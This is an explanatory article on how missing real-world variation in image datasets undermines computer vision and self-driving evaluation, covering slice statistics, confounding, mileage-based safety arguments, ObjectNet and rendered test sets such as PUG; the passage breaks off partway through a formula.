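# Real-world variation in training and test data, and the use of driving simulators to supply it

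## What it means for data to lack variation

A computer vision system is software that identifies what images show, such as which object is in a photograph, where the pedestrians are in a street scene, or which part of the picture is road. Developers build nearly all such systems with machine learning. They fit a model to a large collection of images labeled with the right answers, then use the model on new images. Self-driving cars depend on these models, usually together with other sensors such as lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

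How well a model works depends heavily on what its training data contained. If nearly every picture shows a dry street in daylight, the model may do well in those conditions but fail in fog, at night or when a familiar object appears from an unusual side. Large datasets can have the same problem. KITTI, a set of driving recordings from 2012 that is still widely used in research, holds about 80,000 frames, but all of them come from German cities in ideal weather (Sarker, Maples and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Review on Traffic Datasets and Simulators for Autonomous Vehicles*).

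A *factor of variation* is a property of a scene that can change while the correct answer stays the same or remains known. Fog is one example, because a car in fog is still a car. Viewpoint is another. Moving the camera changes where the car appears in the image, but anyone who knows the camera's position can work out the new correct answer. *Controlled variation* means changing one or more factors by known amounts while holding the others fixed or balanced, such as by photographing the same junction from the same spot in clear air, light fog and dense fog.

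*Domain shift* is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those in testing or use. *Robustness* is how well a model maintains its performance when conditions change. A model that scores 95% in clear weather and 93% in rain is more robust to rain than one that scores 97% and 70%. A *slice* is the set of examples in a dataset that share given conditions, such as rain at night.

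A driving system is meant to work within its *operational design domain*, a specified set of road, weather, speed and traffic conditions. A shuttle designed for a dry campus at 15 miles an hour does not need to handle snow on a motorway, provided that it can detect when snow begins and stop safely. The domain determines which gaps in a dataset matter. A lack of fog in the data is a defect if the domain includes fog. If it does not, the developer still needs some foggy images to check that the system recognises fog as outside its domain.

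### Training, validation and test sets

Developers divide their data into three sets. The model learns from the *training set*, as an optimisation procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers on these images come close to the recorded ones. Developers use the *validation set* to make choices during development, such as which version to keep or when to stop training. They leave the *test set* until the end, then use it to estimate how well the finished model will do on new images. If they keep adjusting the model after looking at its test score, they end up with a version that happens to suit those particular images, and the score is no longer a reliable estimate.

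Developers usually gather one pool of images and split it at random into training, validation and test sets. The test score is then a fair estimate of how the model will perform on further images from the same pool. With video, this holds only if each journey is kept within one set, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. But anything missing from the pool is missing from all three sets. If the pool contains no fog, for example, the model doesn't learn about fog in training, and the validation results give developers no reason to prefer a version that copes with it. The model can still score well on the test set, and its weakness in fog will go unnoticed until the car is on the road.

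### Weak slices inside good averages

Even when a test set does contain the difficult condition, the headline score may barely register it. Overall accuracy is the sum, over all slices, of each slice's share of the images multiplied by the accuracy on that slice:

overall accuracy = (share₁ × accuracy₁) + (share₂ × accuracy₂) + …

A test set might contain 99% clear-weather images and 1% rainy-night images. A model that is right on 95% of the clear-weather images and 40% of the rainy-night images has an overall accuracy of 0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × 40 = 94.45%. That is only about half a point below its clear-weather accuracy, even though the model fails on most rainy-night images.

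The same calculation can mislead a developer who is choosing between two improvements. Raising clear-weather accuracy from 95% to 96% adds 0.99 points to the average, while raising rainy-night accuracy from 40% to 100% adds only 0.6. Someone who looks only at the average will choose the first. Training has a similar bias because, as *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) notes, developers usually train models to optimise average performance and often have labels only for broad classes, not for the subclasses within them.

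Some of the best-documented cases come from medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) named the presence of unrecognised subsets in such data "hidden stratification" and reported performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. The affected subsets tended to be rare and to have poor labels, subtle visual features or misleading correlations.

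Accuracy can mislead even after someone has found the right subgroup to check. In a more recent example, from *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), a model classified 89% of cases correctly among men with a high body-mass index but caught only 10% of the positive cases (its sensitivity). Its accuracy came almost entirely from the negative cases, of which it got 95% right. Together, these figures imply that only about 7% of the subgroup was positive.

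The remedy in *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) is to evaluate a system separately on each relevant subset, which the US Food and Drug Administration also expects before it approves such a product. The paper acknowledges that identifying the subsets at risk is a major challenge and takes extensive knowledge of how the system will be used. For a driving system, a few candidates are obvious, such as rain, darkness and low sun, but an evaluator can only report results for subsets that somebody has thought of and labelled.

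### Small slices and rare combinations

Suppose the evaluator has labelled the rainy-night slice, which holds 100 images, and the model gets 90 of them right. If the images are independent, the standard error of a proportion p measured on n images is √(p(1−p)/n), which here is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 96%. A new version that scores 93% on a similar slice may therefore be no better.

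The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of images, so halving the 6-point error takes 400 images, and getting it down to 1 point takes about 3,500. If rainy nights make up 1% of everything a fleet records, the developer has to gather some 350,000 images to obtain those 3,500. Frames from one drive also resemble each other, so the effective number of images is smaller than the count. The estimate for the clinical subgroup above is also imprecise. Its reported sensitivity is 10%, with a 95% interval of 10 points either way, so the data are compatible with a model that catches almost no positive cases and with one that catches a fifth of them.

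Combinations of rare conditions are even rarer. If 10% of images are taken at night, 1% are taken in fog and 5% show a cyclist, and the three occur independently, then the share of images with all three is 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005. A dataset of 10,000 images will contain, on average, 0.5 images of a cyclist in fog at night, and there is about a 61% chance that it contains none. A developer would need two million images to expect 100 of them.

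Treating these conditions as independent is a simplification. Fog is more common at some hours than others, and cyclists may stay home when it is foggy, so the true figure could be higher or lower, though it will still be small. Each added yes-or-no factor doubles the number of possible combinations, so ten factors give 1,024, and testers have to choose among them.

### Confounded factors

Rarity means having too few images of something, and adding more can fix it, at least in principle. *Confounding* is a different problem, in which two factors change together in the data, so that no analysis can tell their effects apart.

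Imagine that a company records by day in one city and by night in another, and finds the following accuracies (the numbers are invented):

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| City A | 95% | no data |
| City B | no data | 70% |

The score drops by 25 points between the two filled cells. The drop may come entirely from darkness, entirely from City B, with its narrower streets and unfamiliar signs, or from any mix of the two. Another million images from the same two cells would measure the drop more exactly but wouldn't show its cause. Images from an empty cell would help. If the company drives in City A at night and the model scores 92%, then darkness lowers the score there by about 3 points, and most of the drop comes either from City B itself or from some difficulty that arises only when City B is dark. Images from the fourth cell, City B in daylight, would separate those two explanations.

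Confounding also causes problems in training. If every night image comes from City B, a model can learn to treat City B's lamp posts as a sign of night, or learn what pedestrians look like after dark only from how people dress there. The model will do well on a test set with the same pairing but may fail on data without it. Controlled variation is designed to break such pairings, which are common in ordinary driving data because operators send their fleets where and when it suits them.

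### Why more driving does not settle the matter

A large enough fleet might eventually meet every situation and show by its record that it is safe. For the worst outcomes, a simple calculation gives how long that would take. Suppose vehicles cover n miles without a certain kind of event, and let p be the true chance of that event in any one mile. The probability of such a record is (1−p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% level, the highest p compatible with the record is the one that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1−p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

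This is the "rule of three". *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends it for trials of more than 30 people in which no side effect appeared, and warns that a treatment may cause side effects even if a trial detects none.

The projected US road death rate for 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n ≈ 273 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to support, at 95% confidence, the claim that it is no deadlier than ordinary traffic. One death would raise the requirement to about 430 million miles. The required distance also increases as people drive more safely. *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (Fox 32 Chicago, 2026)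 gives the agency's national rate for January to June 2026 as 1.02, which corresponds to 294 million miles.

The argument goes back to *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at RAND, an American policy institute. Using the death rate for 2013, they arrived at a figure of 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until it had recorded 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety before cars went on sale.

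Fleets have since grown far beyond what that example assumed. By its own count, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the calculation. That is plenty for studying injuries, which are much more frequent than deaths, and the company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. But Waymo's tables combine deaths with serious injuries, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company does not yet have the mileage to analyse fatal crashes separately. The miles also go back to 2019, and the software has changed since then, so the total overstates the evidence about the version now on the road.

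Total mileage is also a poor measure of variation. These miles come from five metropolitan areas, all in the American South and West; Waymo cautions that it practically never snows where it operates and that its comparison cannot account for every difference, such as time of day, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*. The rule of three also applies to each subset of the miles. If 1% of 273 million clean miles were foggy, the fleet would have 2.73 million clean miles in fog, and the upper bound on its death rate in fog would be about 110 per 100 million miles, a hundred times the national average. Another year on the same streets would tighten the overall bound but do little to tighten the bound for fog and nothing to tighten the one for snow.

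### Ways to obtain variation

Developers have several ways to get the conditions that ordinary recording misses. They can *collect* them by sending vehicles out in the places, seasons and hours in which they occur. They can *stage* them on a closed track with rain machines and dummy pedestrians. They can *alter* existing images, such as by adding fog or darkness to photographs that already have labels. They can *render* new images from three-dimensional models in a simulator, where they can set the weather, light and viewpoint, and the labels come from the scene itself. Or they can *generate* images with a model trained on recordings, which produces new sensor data in response to instructions or actions.

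Collecting data on the road gives developers real sensor data but almost no control over what else changes along with the weather. Rendering gives them close control and lets them put a simulated child in front of a car without endangering anyone, but it only approximates details such as raindrops and headlights. Generated scenes can look more lifelike than rendered ones because the model has learned from real recordings. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, stresses that these scenes are still synthetic.

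### Open-loop tests, closed-loop tests and the simulation-to-reality gap

A driving system acts as well as sees, which affects how it can be tested. *Open-loop testing* runs a model on fixed recordings and compares its output with the right answer or with what the human driver did. In *closed-loop testing*, the model's actions change what it sees next. If the system steers slightly too far left in an open-loop test, the next frame still shows the original driver's view from the middle of the lane, and the test counts one small error. In a closed-loop test, the next frame shows the car a little off centre, and the system may then correct itself or keep drifting until it hits the kerb. The two kinds of test can show failures on different inputs, according to work cited by Lambertenghi and colleagues. A drive on a real road is also a closed loop, but a simulator is usually the only practical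 place to run a closed-loop test in fog at night with a cyclist ahead.

Using a simulator introduces the *simulation-to-reality gap*, the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the matching real situation. The gap can arise in the image (fog that scatters headlights wrongly), in the behaviour of other road users, or in the vehicle itself (brakes that grip better on a wet road than real ones). Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways it can spoil a test. If the simulator is less demanding than reality, the car passes where the real car would crash, which produces false confidence. Faults in the simulator can also produce false alarms, so that engineers spend their time on failures no real car would have.

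A system can be robust across every weather setting in a simulator and still fail in real rain. There is little evidence on how often this happens. Only 61 of the 235 studies reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that reports only sensor data can show that simulated camera images resemble real ones, but not whether the car would brake in the same place.

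## ObjectNet, a photographic test set with controlled viewpoints and backgrounds

People choose what to photograph and share, so photographs on the web tend to show objects in typical poses and settings. A chair usually appears upright, seen from the front, in a room where chairs belong. ImageNet, a collection of web photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, has this bias, and it has long been the standard dataset for training and comparing models that recognise objects. Because the objects in it are correlated with their poses and settings, a model can score well partly by relying on those cues, for example by identifying a kettle from the kitchen around it.

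Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* by paying people to take new photographs following instructions. The test set contains 50,000 photographs of household objects in 313 categories. The software that issued the instructions randomly chose each object's rotation, the room and the camera angle.

### Taking the photographs

The workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and took the pictures at home with their phones. Each photograph had an assigned room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three camera angles (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. A worker first chose an object they owned from a list of ten. The phone then showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, rotating from the object's usual position to the assigned one. The box stayed on the screen while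 the worker lined the object up with it, which workers could do to within about 20 degrees. Workers saw only a short description of the object for nearly every category, because an example picture might have led them to pick items that looked like it.

The researchers received 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and discarded about 48% of them. The most common problem, found in 23% of the images, was that workers who didn't have the object photographed a picture of it on a screen. At the reported 1.5 minutes per object and $10 an hour, the collection would have cost about $24,000 in wages, or 48 cents for each image kept. Rendering images is a cheaper way to control the same factors.

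Random assignment makes a teapot as likely to be photographed in a bathroom as in a kitchen. It balances each factor separately, but four rooms, three angles and 50 rotations make 600 combinations, and an average category has only about 160 images, so most combinations are missing for a typical category. Some bias also remains, because people hold some objects more often than others and certain objects are hard to balance in odd positions. The researchers did not control lighting, and they left out anything alive, dangerous or too large to move. ObjectNet therefore has no cars or pedestrians, and it is relevant to driving only as evidence of how vision models handle unfamiliar views.

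### The fall in accuracy

Barbu and colleagues tested six well-known models trained on ImageNet: AlexNet (2012), VGG-19, ResNet-152, Inception-v4, NASNet-A (2018) and PNASNet-5L (2018). They compared each model's accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet, using only the 113 categories that the two datasets share. Every model scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet. The drop was about as large when they counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the model's first five guesses. Newer models did better than older ones on both datasets, but the gap between the datasets did not shrink.

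ResNet-152 got 29% of the shared-category images right. To find out why accuracy had fallen, the researchers broke down its results by room, camera angle and object rotation. For each category, they ranked the rooms from best to worst, then averaged over categories. Accuracy was 15 percentage points higher in the best room than in the worst. The same procedure gave a gap of 15 points for camera angle and 20 for rotation. The researchers concluded that these three factors explained much of the fall.

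This method exaggerates the effects, because ranking noisy estimates produces a gap even where no real difference exists. Each shared category has about 164 images, or 41 per room. At 29% accuracy, the standard error of an estimate from 41 images is √(0.29 × 0.71/41), or about 7 points. On average, the best of four such estimates will exceed the worst by about two standard errors, or nearly 15 points. For three camera angles, chance alone would produce a gap of about 10 points. These figures are somewhat too high, since accuracy varies less by chance in very easy and very hard categories, but chance could still account for much of the reported effect of the room. The researchers could have avoided the problem by using half the images to find each category's worst room and the other half to measure the loss there.

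The overall fall of 40 to 45 points in accuracy does not depend on this ranking. It is less certain how much of the fall comes from the three controlled factors and how much from other differences between phone pictures taken in people's homes and typical ImageNet photographs.

### How much of the fall came from clutter

One such difference is the number of objects in each photograph. Borji (2020) pointed out in *ObjectNet Dataset* that an ImageNet photograph often shows a single object close up, while many ObjectNet photographs show several objects but label only one. If a picture of a banana on a plate is labelled "banana", a model that answers "plate" is marked wrong. Barbu and colleagues had described the ObjectNet images as easy in this respect, with objects near the centre and many backgrounds fairly clear.

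Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images of the shared categories and ran models on only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points above the published ObjectNet scores. That comparison probably understates the benefit of cropping, because Barbu and colleagues had not released their code and Borji's set-up gave lower scores on whole images than theirs. When he tested both whole and cropped images with his own code, cropping added 20 to 30 points. The most striking improvement was for bananas, from 27% to 70%.

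Clutter in this broad sense, which includes small objects and ambiguous labels, therefore explains at least 10 to 15 points of the original fall and perhaps as many as 30. Subtracting 10 to 15 points leaves a loss of 25 to 35. Even if cropping added 30 points to the best published scores, Borji estimated that a gap of at least 15 points would remain. The gap could be larger, because he compared cropped ObjectNet images with uncropped ImageNet ones, and cropping might have raised the ImageNet scores too.

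Some of the remaining gap probably comes from flaws in the test. Borji found wrong labels, objects identifiable only by the writing on them, and pairs of categories that are easy to confuse, such as bath towels and dishrags, but he did not count how often these problems occurred. He still agreed with the main conclusion that the models of the time did much worse on ObjectNet than one would expect from their ImageNet scores.

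### Artificial corruptions and natural shifts

ImageNet-C, a test set that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, controls variation by editing existing ImageNet photographs. It adds noise, blur, snow, frost, fog and other corruptions at graded levels of severity. This costs far less than having people photograph objects in their homes. It also gives a cleaner comparison, because the tester has the same photograph with and without the corruption and can see at what severity the model's answer changes. But these edits can't change the viewpoint or the background, for example to show a chair from below or in a bathroom.

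Image corruption can make ObjectNet's photographs even harder to classify. In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021), a longer version of his study, Borji applied 14 corruptions of the ImageNet-C type to 1,130 ObjectNet images. At the middle of three severity levels, accuracy was below 20% for impulse noise, frost, zoom blur and snow. Cropping to the object improved accuracy for every type of corruption.

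In 2020, Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. As Borji summarises their results, robustness to artificial changes in images only weakly predicted robustness to natural ones, so developers cannot rely on the easier artificial tests alone. Some of the apparent robustness only reflected higher overall accuracy. A model that recognises objects better in clean images will usually do better on difficult ones too, so a fair comparison needs models with similar accuracy on the ordinary test set. Training on larger and more varied data improved robustness to natural changes but did not completely close the accuracy gap.

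More recent models allow a rough check of these findings. *DINOv3* (2025) compared large pretrained vision models by freezing each one and training a simple classifier on top of it with ImageNet's training images. Some of the results were:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE core | 89.3% | 80.2% | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 79.0% | 19.6 |
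| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 78.6% | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 71.9% | 33.0 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9% | 69.7% | 31.2 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 88.0% | 68.4% | 27.1 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 66.4% | 24.1 |

EVA-CLIP and AM-RADIOv2.5 score almost the same on ImageNet, but AM-RADIOv2.5 handles corruptions better and scores 3.5 points lower on ObjectNet. DINOv2 has the third-lowest corruption error in the table and the lowest ObjectNet score. The results on the two tests are still somewhat related, since the same two models do best on both. This pattern fits the weak link that Taori and colleagues reported, though seven models are too few to measure it well. Developers who want to know how a model handles unusual viewpoints therefore need to test that directly.

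### What larger and more varied training data changed

The best model in the table scores about 9 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, compared with a drop of 40 to 45 points for the 2019 models. The comparison is inexact because the new ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 categories, while the ObjectNet scores cover only the categories shared by both datasets, but the improvement is clearly large.

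Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, also tested Meta's PE core "zero-shot", meaning that it picked the category name that best matched each image, without any training on the category labels. It got 88.2% of the images right in the 113 categories shared with ImageNet and 79.0% in all 313. Google's SigLIP 2 was close behind, at 88.0% and 78.1%. PE core scored higher on the shared categories than it did zero-shot on ImageNet (85.4%), but ImageNet has many more categories to confuse, including several very similar ones.

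Model size alone does not explain the improvement. Web-DINO and DINOv3 both have 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and learn without human labels, yet their ObjectNet scores differ by 9 points. In the zero-shot tests, a 17.5-billion-parameter version of EVA-CLIP scored 83.6%, while a 0.3-billion-parameter version of PE core scored 84.7% at the same image resolution. The smaller model had the advantage of learning partly by imitating the full-sized PE core, and the PE core family trained on 5.4 billion captioned images, compared with 2 billion for EVA-CLIP.

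Bolya and colleagues also gained 2.4 points on ObjectNet by varying a fixed set of training images. They cropped the images at random, changed their brightness and colour saturation, and flipped them left to right. A final round of training on 22 million captioned videos added about one more point, perhaps because a video often shows an object from several angles.

These results show that the weakness found in 2019 was not a permanent limit of neural networks, but they don't show that a model can now recognise an object from an angle unlike any in its training data. The six original models learned from ImageNet alone, whereas the newer ones trained on billions of web images, which probably include many cluttered kitchens and overturned chairs. ObjectNet may therefore no longer be much of a domain shift for the newer models.

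People did better than the early models, but the evidence on how much better is limited. Barbu and colleagues reported accuracy of around 95% across seven annotators and called the result preliminary. The annotators had most trouble with unusual examples of an object and with views that hid its shape. Borji noted that they also had an easier task than the models, because they said which objects were present in the scene, while a model had to give the one label scored as correct. The gap between 88.2% and 95% is therefore a poor measure of how far the best models of 2025 were behind people.

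### The test-only rule

ObjectNet has no training set. Its licence, as copied in Hugging Face's *objectnet / LICENSE*, permits research and commercial use but forbids using the images to tune the parameters of any model. Anyone who posts an image online must keep the one-pixel red border around it, which is meant to help people search the web for ObjectNet images that have been copied into other datasets. Testers remove the border before running a model.

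The rule against training on ObjectNet's photographs keeps a model from learning the test's quirks. If developers could train on half of the photographs, a model might learn which objects Mechanical Turk workers tend to hold in their hands, and its score on the other half would rise even if it were no better at recognising objects in general.

Barbu and colleagues made one exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet, to measure how much it would help. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on images from the shared categories. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight images per category, to 45% with 16 and to 50% with 64. They considered this a small gain, because eight images per category had raised accuracy by about 37 points on 11 other datasets, and they took this as evidence that the controls themselves made the test hard. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems,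 because the 37-point gains appear to start from models that had seen a single image of each category, whereas ResNet-152 had already learned these categories from ImageNet. Retraining only the last layer also leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so the result is a poor guide to what a model could learn if all its layers were trained on objects in unusual poses.

ObjectNet's licence forbids tuning parameters on its images, but developers can still use the test set to choose between models. Bolya and colleagues tracked results on six benchmarks, including ObjectNet, while they refined their training method. This complies with the licence because they tuned no parameters on the images, but it partly turns ObjectNet into a validation set, so the final score is probably slightly too high. Barbu and colleagues anticipated this problem and built their collection system so that they could replace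 the photographs regularly.

ObjectNet records the assigned room, angle and rotation of every photograph, which is the information a developer would need to train a model on balanced views and find out which factors matter. The licence does not allow that experiment, so anyone who wants to run it needs another set of images with the same controls.

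## Rendered objects with one factor changed at a time

Researchers know the exact value of every factor in a rendered image, and they can use such images for training as well as testing. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues, 2022) uses them to measure how much accuracy vision models lose when one property of a scene changes, and how much varied training data the models need to recover it.

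The team took 54 classes of object from 3D Warehouse, an online library of three-dimensional models, with 50 objects in each class. They placed the objects in front of photographic backgrounds and controlled five factors: position in the frame, pose, size, colour of the light, and background. Each factor has a usual value, such as upright for pose, which represents how objects mostly appear in ordinary photographs.

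In the main part of the dataset, one factor changes while the other four keep their usual values. Position, pose, size and lighting colour each take 101 evenly spaced values. The background is one of 25 pictures, five each of sky, water, cities, homes and grass. That makes 429 images per object, or about 1.2 million altogether. Another 5.8 million images show two factors or all five changing together.

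### Turning one object

The renderer turns a bus through 101 angles while keeping its position, size, lighting and background fixed. The correct answer is "bus" at every angle, so if a model is right at the usual angle and wrong after a quarter turn, the change of pose must be the cause.

One bus is too small a sample, so the tester repeats this with many objects and plots the share of correct answers at each angle. A flat curve means that pose doesn't affect the model's accuracy. A sharp dip shows which views the training data should include. The height of the curve matters too, since a model that scores 40% at every angle is robust to pose but still inaccurate.

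Ibrahim and colleagues reduced each curve to one number, the gap, which is the average accuracy over the changed values minus the accuracy at the usual value, on objects the model had not seen in training. One of their 11 models was a vision transformer, a neural network that processes an image as a grid of patches. It was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with 14 million images. The team then fine-tuned it by continuing to train all its parameters on rendered objects in their usual settings. It recognised 84.4% of new objects in the usual pose and 37.5% in changed poses, a gap of −47 points.

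Averaged over the 11 fine-tuned models, accuracy was 83% in the usual settings. It fell by 50 percentage points when pose changed, 22 when background changed, 20 when size changed, 6 when position changed and 3 when lighting colour changed. The researchers suggest that models cope with changes in position and lighting colour because developers can imitate them by shifting or recolouring a flat image. Such edits cannot show parts of an object that are hidden in the original image, such as the underside of a bus.

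They also conclude that fine-tuning harms robustness, because the average pose gap was smaller, at 42 points, when they froze each model and trained a simple classifier on top. But the fine-tuned models got slightly more of the changed poses right (33% against 30%), and their gap was wider because their accuracy in the usual pose had risen more.

### Showing more of the training objects in varied poses

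The researchers then added variation to the training images. In one experiment, they changed from 5% to 95% of each training object's images. The gaps shrank for all five factors, but the pose and size gaps were still large when half the images were changed.

A harder experiment varied only some of the objects and showed the rest in their usual settings alone. The test again used new objects. These are the results for the vision transformer, with the 0% row taken from the earlier test:

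| Share of training objects shown varying | Accuracy, usual pose | Accuracy, changed pose | Accuracy, changed position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 37.5% | 81.7% |
| 5% | 88.9% | 39.8% | 45.8% |
| 25% | 79.6% | 61.4% | 71.8% |
| 50% | 83.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| 75% | 74.1% | 71.5% | 80.0% |
| 95% | 70.7% | 73.8% | 81.9% |

The first three columns come from the pose experiment and the last from a separate experiment on position. Accuracy on changed poses rose by 34 points as the share of objects that varied went from 5% to 95%, and nearly two-thirds of that gain came by 25%.

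At 95% the pose gap has disappeared, but partly because accuracy in the usual pose fell from 88.9% to 70.7%, a loss that a developer would miss by tracking only the gap. The usual-pose scores are imprecise. Most are multiples of 1/54, which suggests one image per class and therefore a standard error of about 5 points. Still, ten of the 11 models were less accurate in the usual pose at 95% than at 5%.

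Training on a little variation can also lower accuracy. The model already handled changes of position well, but varying the position of 5% of the training objects cut its accuracy on such changes from 81.7% to 45.8%. Accuracy returned to its starting level only when nearly all the objects varied. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting. At 5%, only two or three training objects per class appear away from their usual position, and the model may learn the peculiarities of those few objects.

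### Varying some classes and not others

A developer might vary the cars in a training set and hope that the model can then handle the same variation in lorries. To test this transfer, the researchers chose 27 of the 54 classes at random and varied one factor for half the objects in each. The other 27 classes appeared only in their usual settings.

After fine-tuning, accuracy averaged 50 points lower on classes that had not varied than on those that had. For pose, the difference was 60 points. Unvaried classes benefited only if they were very similar to a varied one, as measured by how closely a language model's word representations matched.

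The paper compares the 50-point gap with the average gap of about 20 points in models that had seen no variation, and concludes that partial variation made matters worse. But the 20-point gap is between changed and usual images, while the 50-point gap is between two groups of classes. The 50-point gap would grow even if the varied classes improved and the others stayed the same.

The conclusion still holds for most of the factors. For position, the varied classes scored 46 points higher than the unvaried ones. Since no class can score above 100%, the unvaried classes scored at most 54%. Models trained with no variation at all averaged 76% on changed positions, so the unvaried classes lost at least 22 points. The same calculation gives a loss of at least 29 points for lighting colour, 10 for size and 7 for background. It is inconclusive for pose because accuracy was so low to begin with.

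Confounding is a likely explanation. In training, every object under oddly coloured light belonged to one of the 27 varied classes, so a model could use the light as evidence for those classes. If a developer adds fog to the training images of cars but never to those of cyclists, a model could similarly learn to classify a dim shape in fog as a car.

### PUG and the use of a game engine

Three of the same researchers, Ibrahim, Bouchacourt and Morcos, then helped make more realistic images with Unreal Engine, software that studios use for video games and film effects. *PUG* (2023), short for Photorealistic Unreal Graphics, describes the resulting datasets. An image takes about a second to render on one graphics processor, and 64 processors rendered a set of 215,040 animal images in about an hour.

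The animal pictures contain every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles. The team trained a network on 50 of the backgrounds, and it reached 80% accuracy on the other 14. Showing some of the animals against every background lowered accuracy on the other animals, much as in the earlier experiment on classes. But when at least ten animals appeared in every texture, the network did better on the others.

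A second set, PUG: ImageNet, covers 151 ImageNet classes and changes one factor at a time. The team tested 11 existing models on it without retraining them. One model, Swin, scored 83.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 42.0% when the background varied and 19.1% when the brightness of the light varied. A vision transformer scored slightly higher on ImageNet, 84.3%, but did worse than Swin on every factor and scored 4.1% when the brightness varied.

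The team found no statistically significant relationship between ImageNet accuracy and robustness. But with only 11 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.6 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. The low scores are also hard to interpret. The published comparison gives no accuracy for the same rendered objects in an easy setting, so some of the shortfall may come from the objects themselves.

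PUG also tested image-text models, which judge how well a caption fits a picture. Each model was given an image of two animals, such as an elephant on the left and a camel on the right, and had to choose between the correct caption and one with the two sides swapped. Guessing would give 50%. The ten models scored between 53% and 56% on this task, and between 52% and 57% when they had to match the colors blue and red to two animals. When the image showed a single animal, they scored between 47% and 52% on whether it was on the left or the right. Most of the models could identify the background scene, so the rendering alone does not explain the low scores.

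Extra training did not fix the problem. The team fine-tuned CLIP, a widely used image-text model, on about 250,000 rendered images with captions that described positions and attributes. Its score on ARO, an older test of how well models understand relations between objects, rose by 8 points. Its score on telling left from right rose by less than one point for images with one animal and not at all for images with two. Some ARO questions offer a choice between a horse eating grass and grass eating a horse, which a model can answer without the picture. The rendered test prevents this because an elephant is as likely to be on the left as on the right. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

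### Gradual changes in light, visibility and viewpoint

*BEHAVIOR Vision Suite* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that changes indoor scenes smoothly, so that a tester can see where a model begins to fail. The team made 211 to 441 videos for each of five factors. Each video follows one target object for about 300 frames while a single factor changes. They ran three object detectors and three segmentation models on these videos.

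Their detection results were:

- *Lighting:* performance improved as a dark room grew brighter, then levelled off at about the middle of the brightness range.
- *Visibility:* performance fell steeply once less than half of the object was in view.
- *Zoom:* middle distances worked best. Very close views cut off the surroundings, and distant ones left the object too small.
- *Pitch:* the detectors generally did better when the camera looked down at the object, perhaps because people often photograph household objects from above.
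- *Articulation:* the further open a door, drawer or laptop was, the worse the detectors did. The researchers suggest that training photographs mostly show such things closed.

Some of these losses are not defects, because lower visibility makes the task itself harder. A person would also struggle to name a chair that is 90% hidden. But an open washing machine is no harder for a person to recognise than a closed one, so the articulation result is better evidence of a gap in the training data.

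Ge and colleagues repeated the tests on smaller sets of real images and reported the same trends for all five factors. They also trained a model on 12,500 synthetic images to tell whether things were open or closed, or were on top of, inside or under something else. Its average precision fell from 93% on new synthetic images to 86% on 910 real images of new objects and scenes, and its recall fell from 93% to 82%.

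### Interactions between factors

Changing one factor at a time can miss failures that occur only when two factors change together. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) describe a rendering tool that lets users combine changes. They tested ResNet-18, a small network trained on ImageNet, with a model of an orange. The network was generally accurate when they doubled the orange's size, but it failed at that size in one well-lit mountain scene. A test that varied size against a single background could easily have missed this failure.

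A full grid of ten values for each of nine factors would take a billion images per object. Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, drew 5,000 images per object instead, using Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each factor's range into equal intervals and draws one value from each. Their nine factors cover the camera, the light and the colour of the background. For each image they computed a margin,

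margin = score of the correct class − highest score of any other class,

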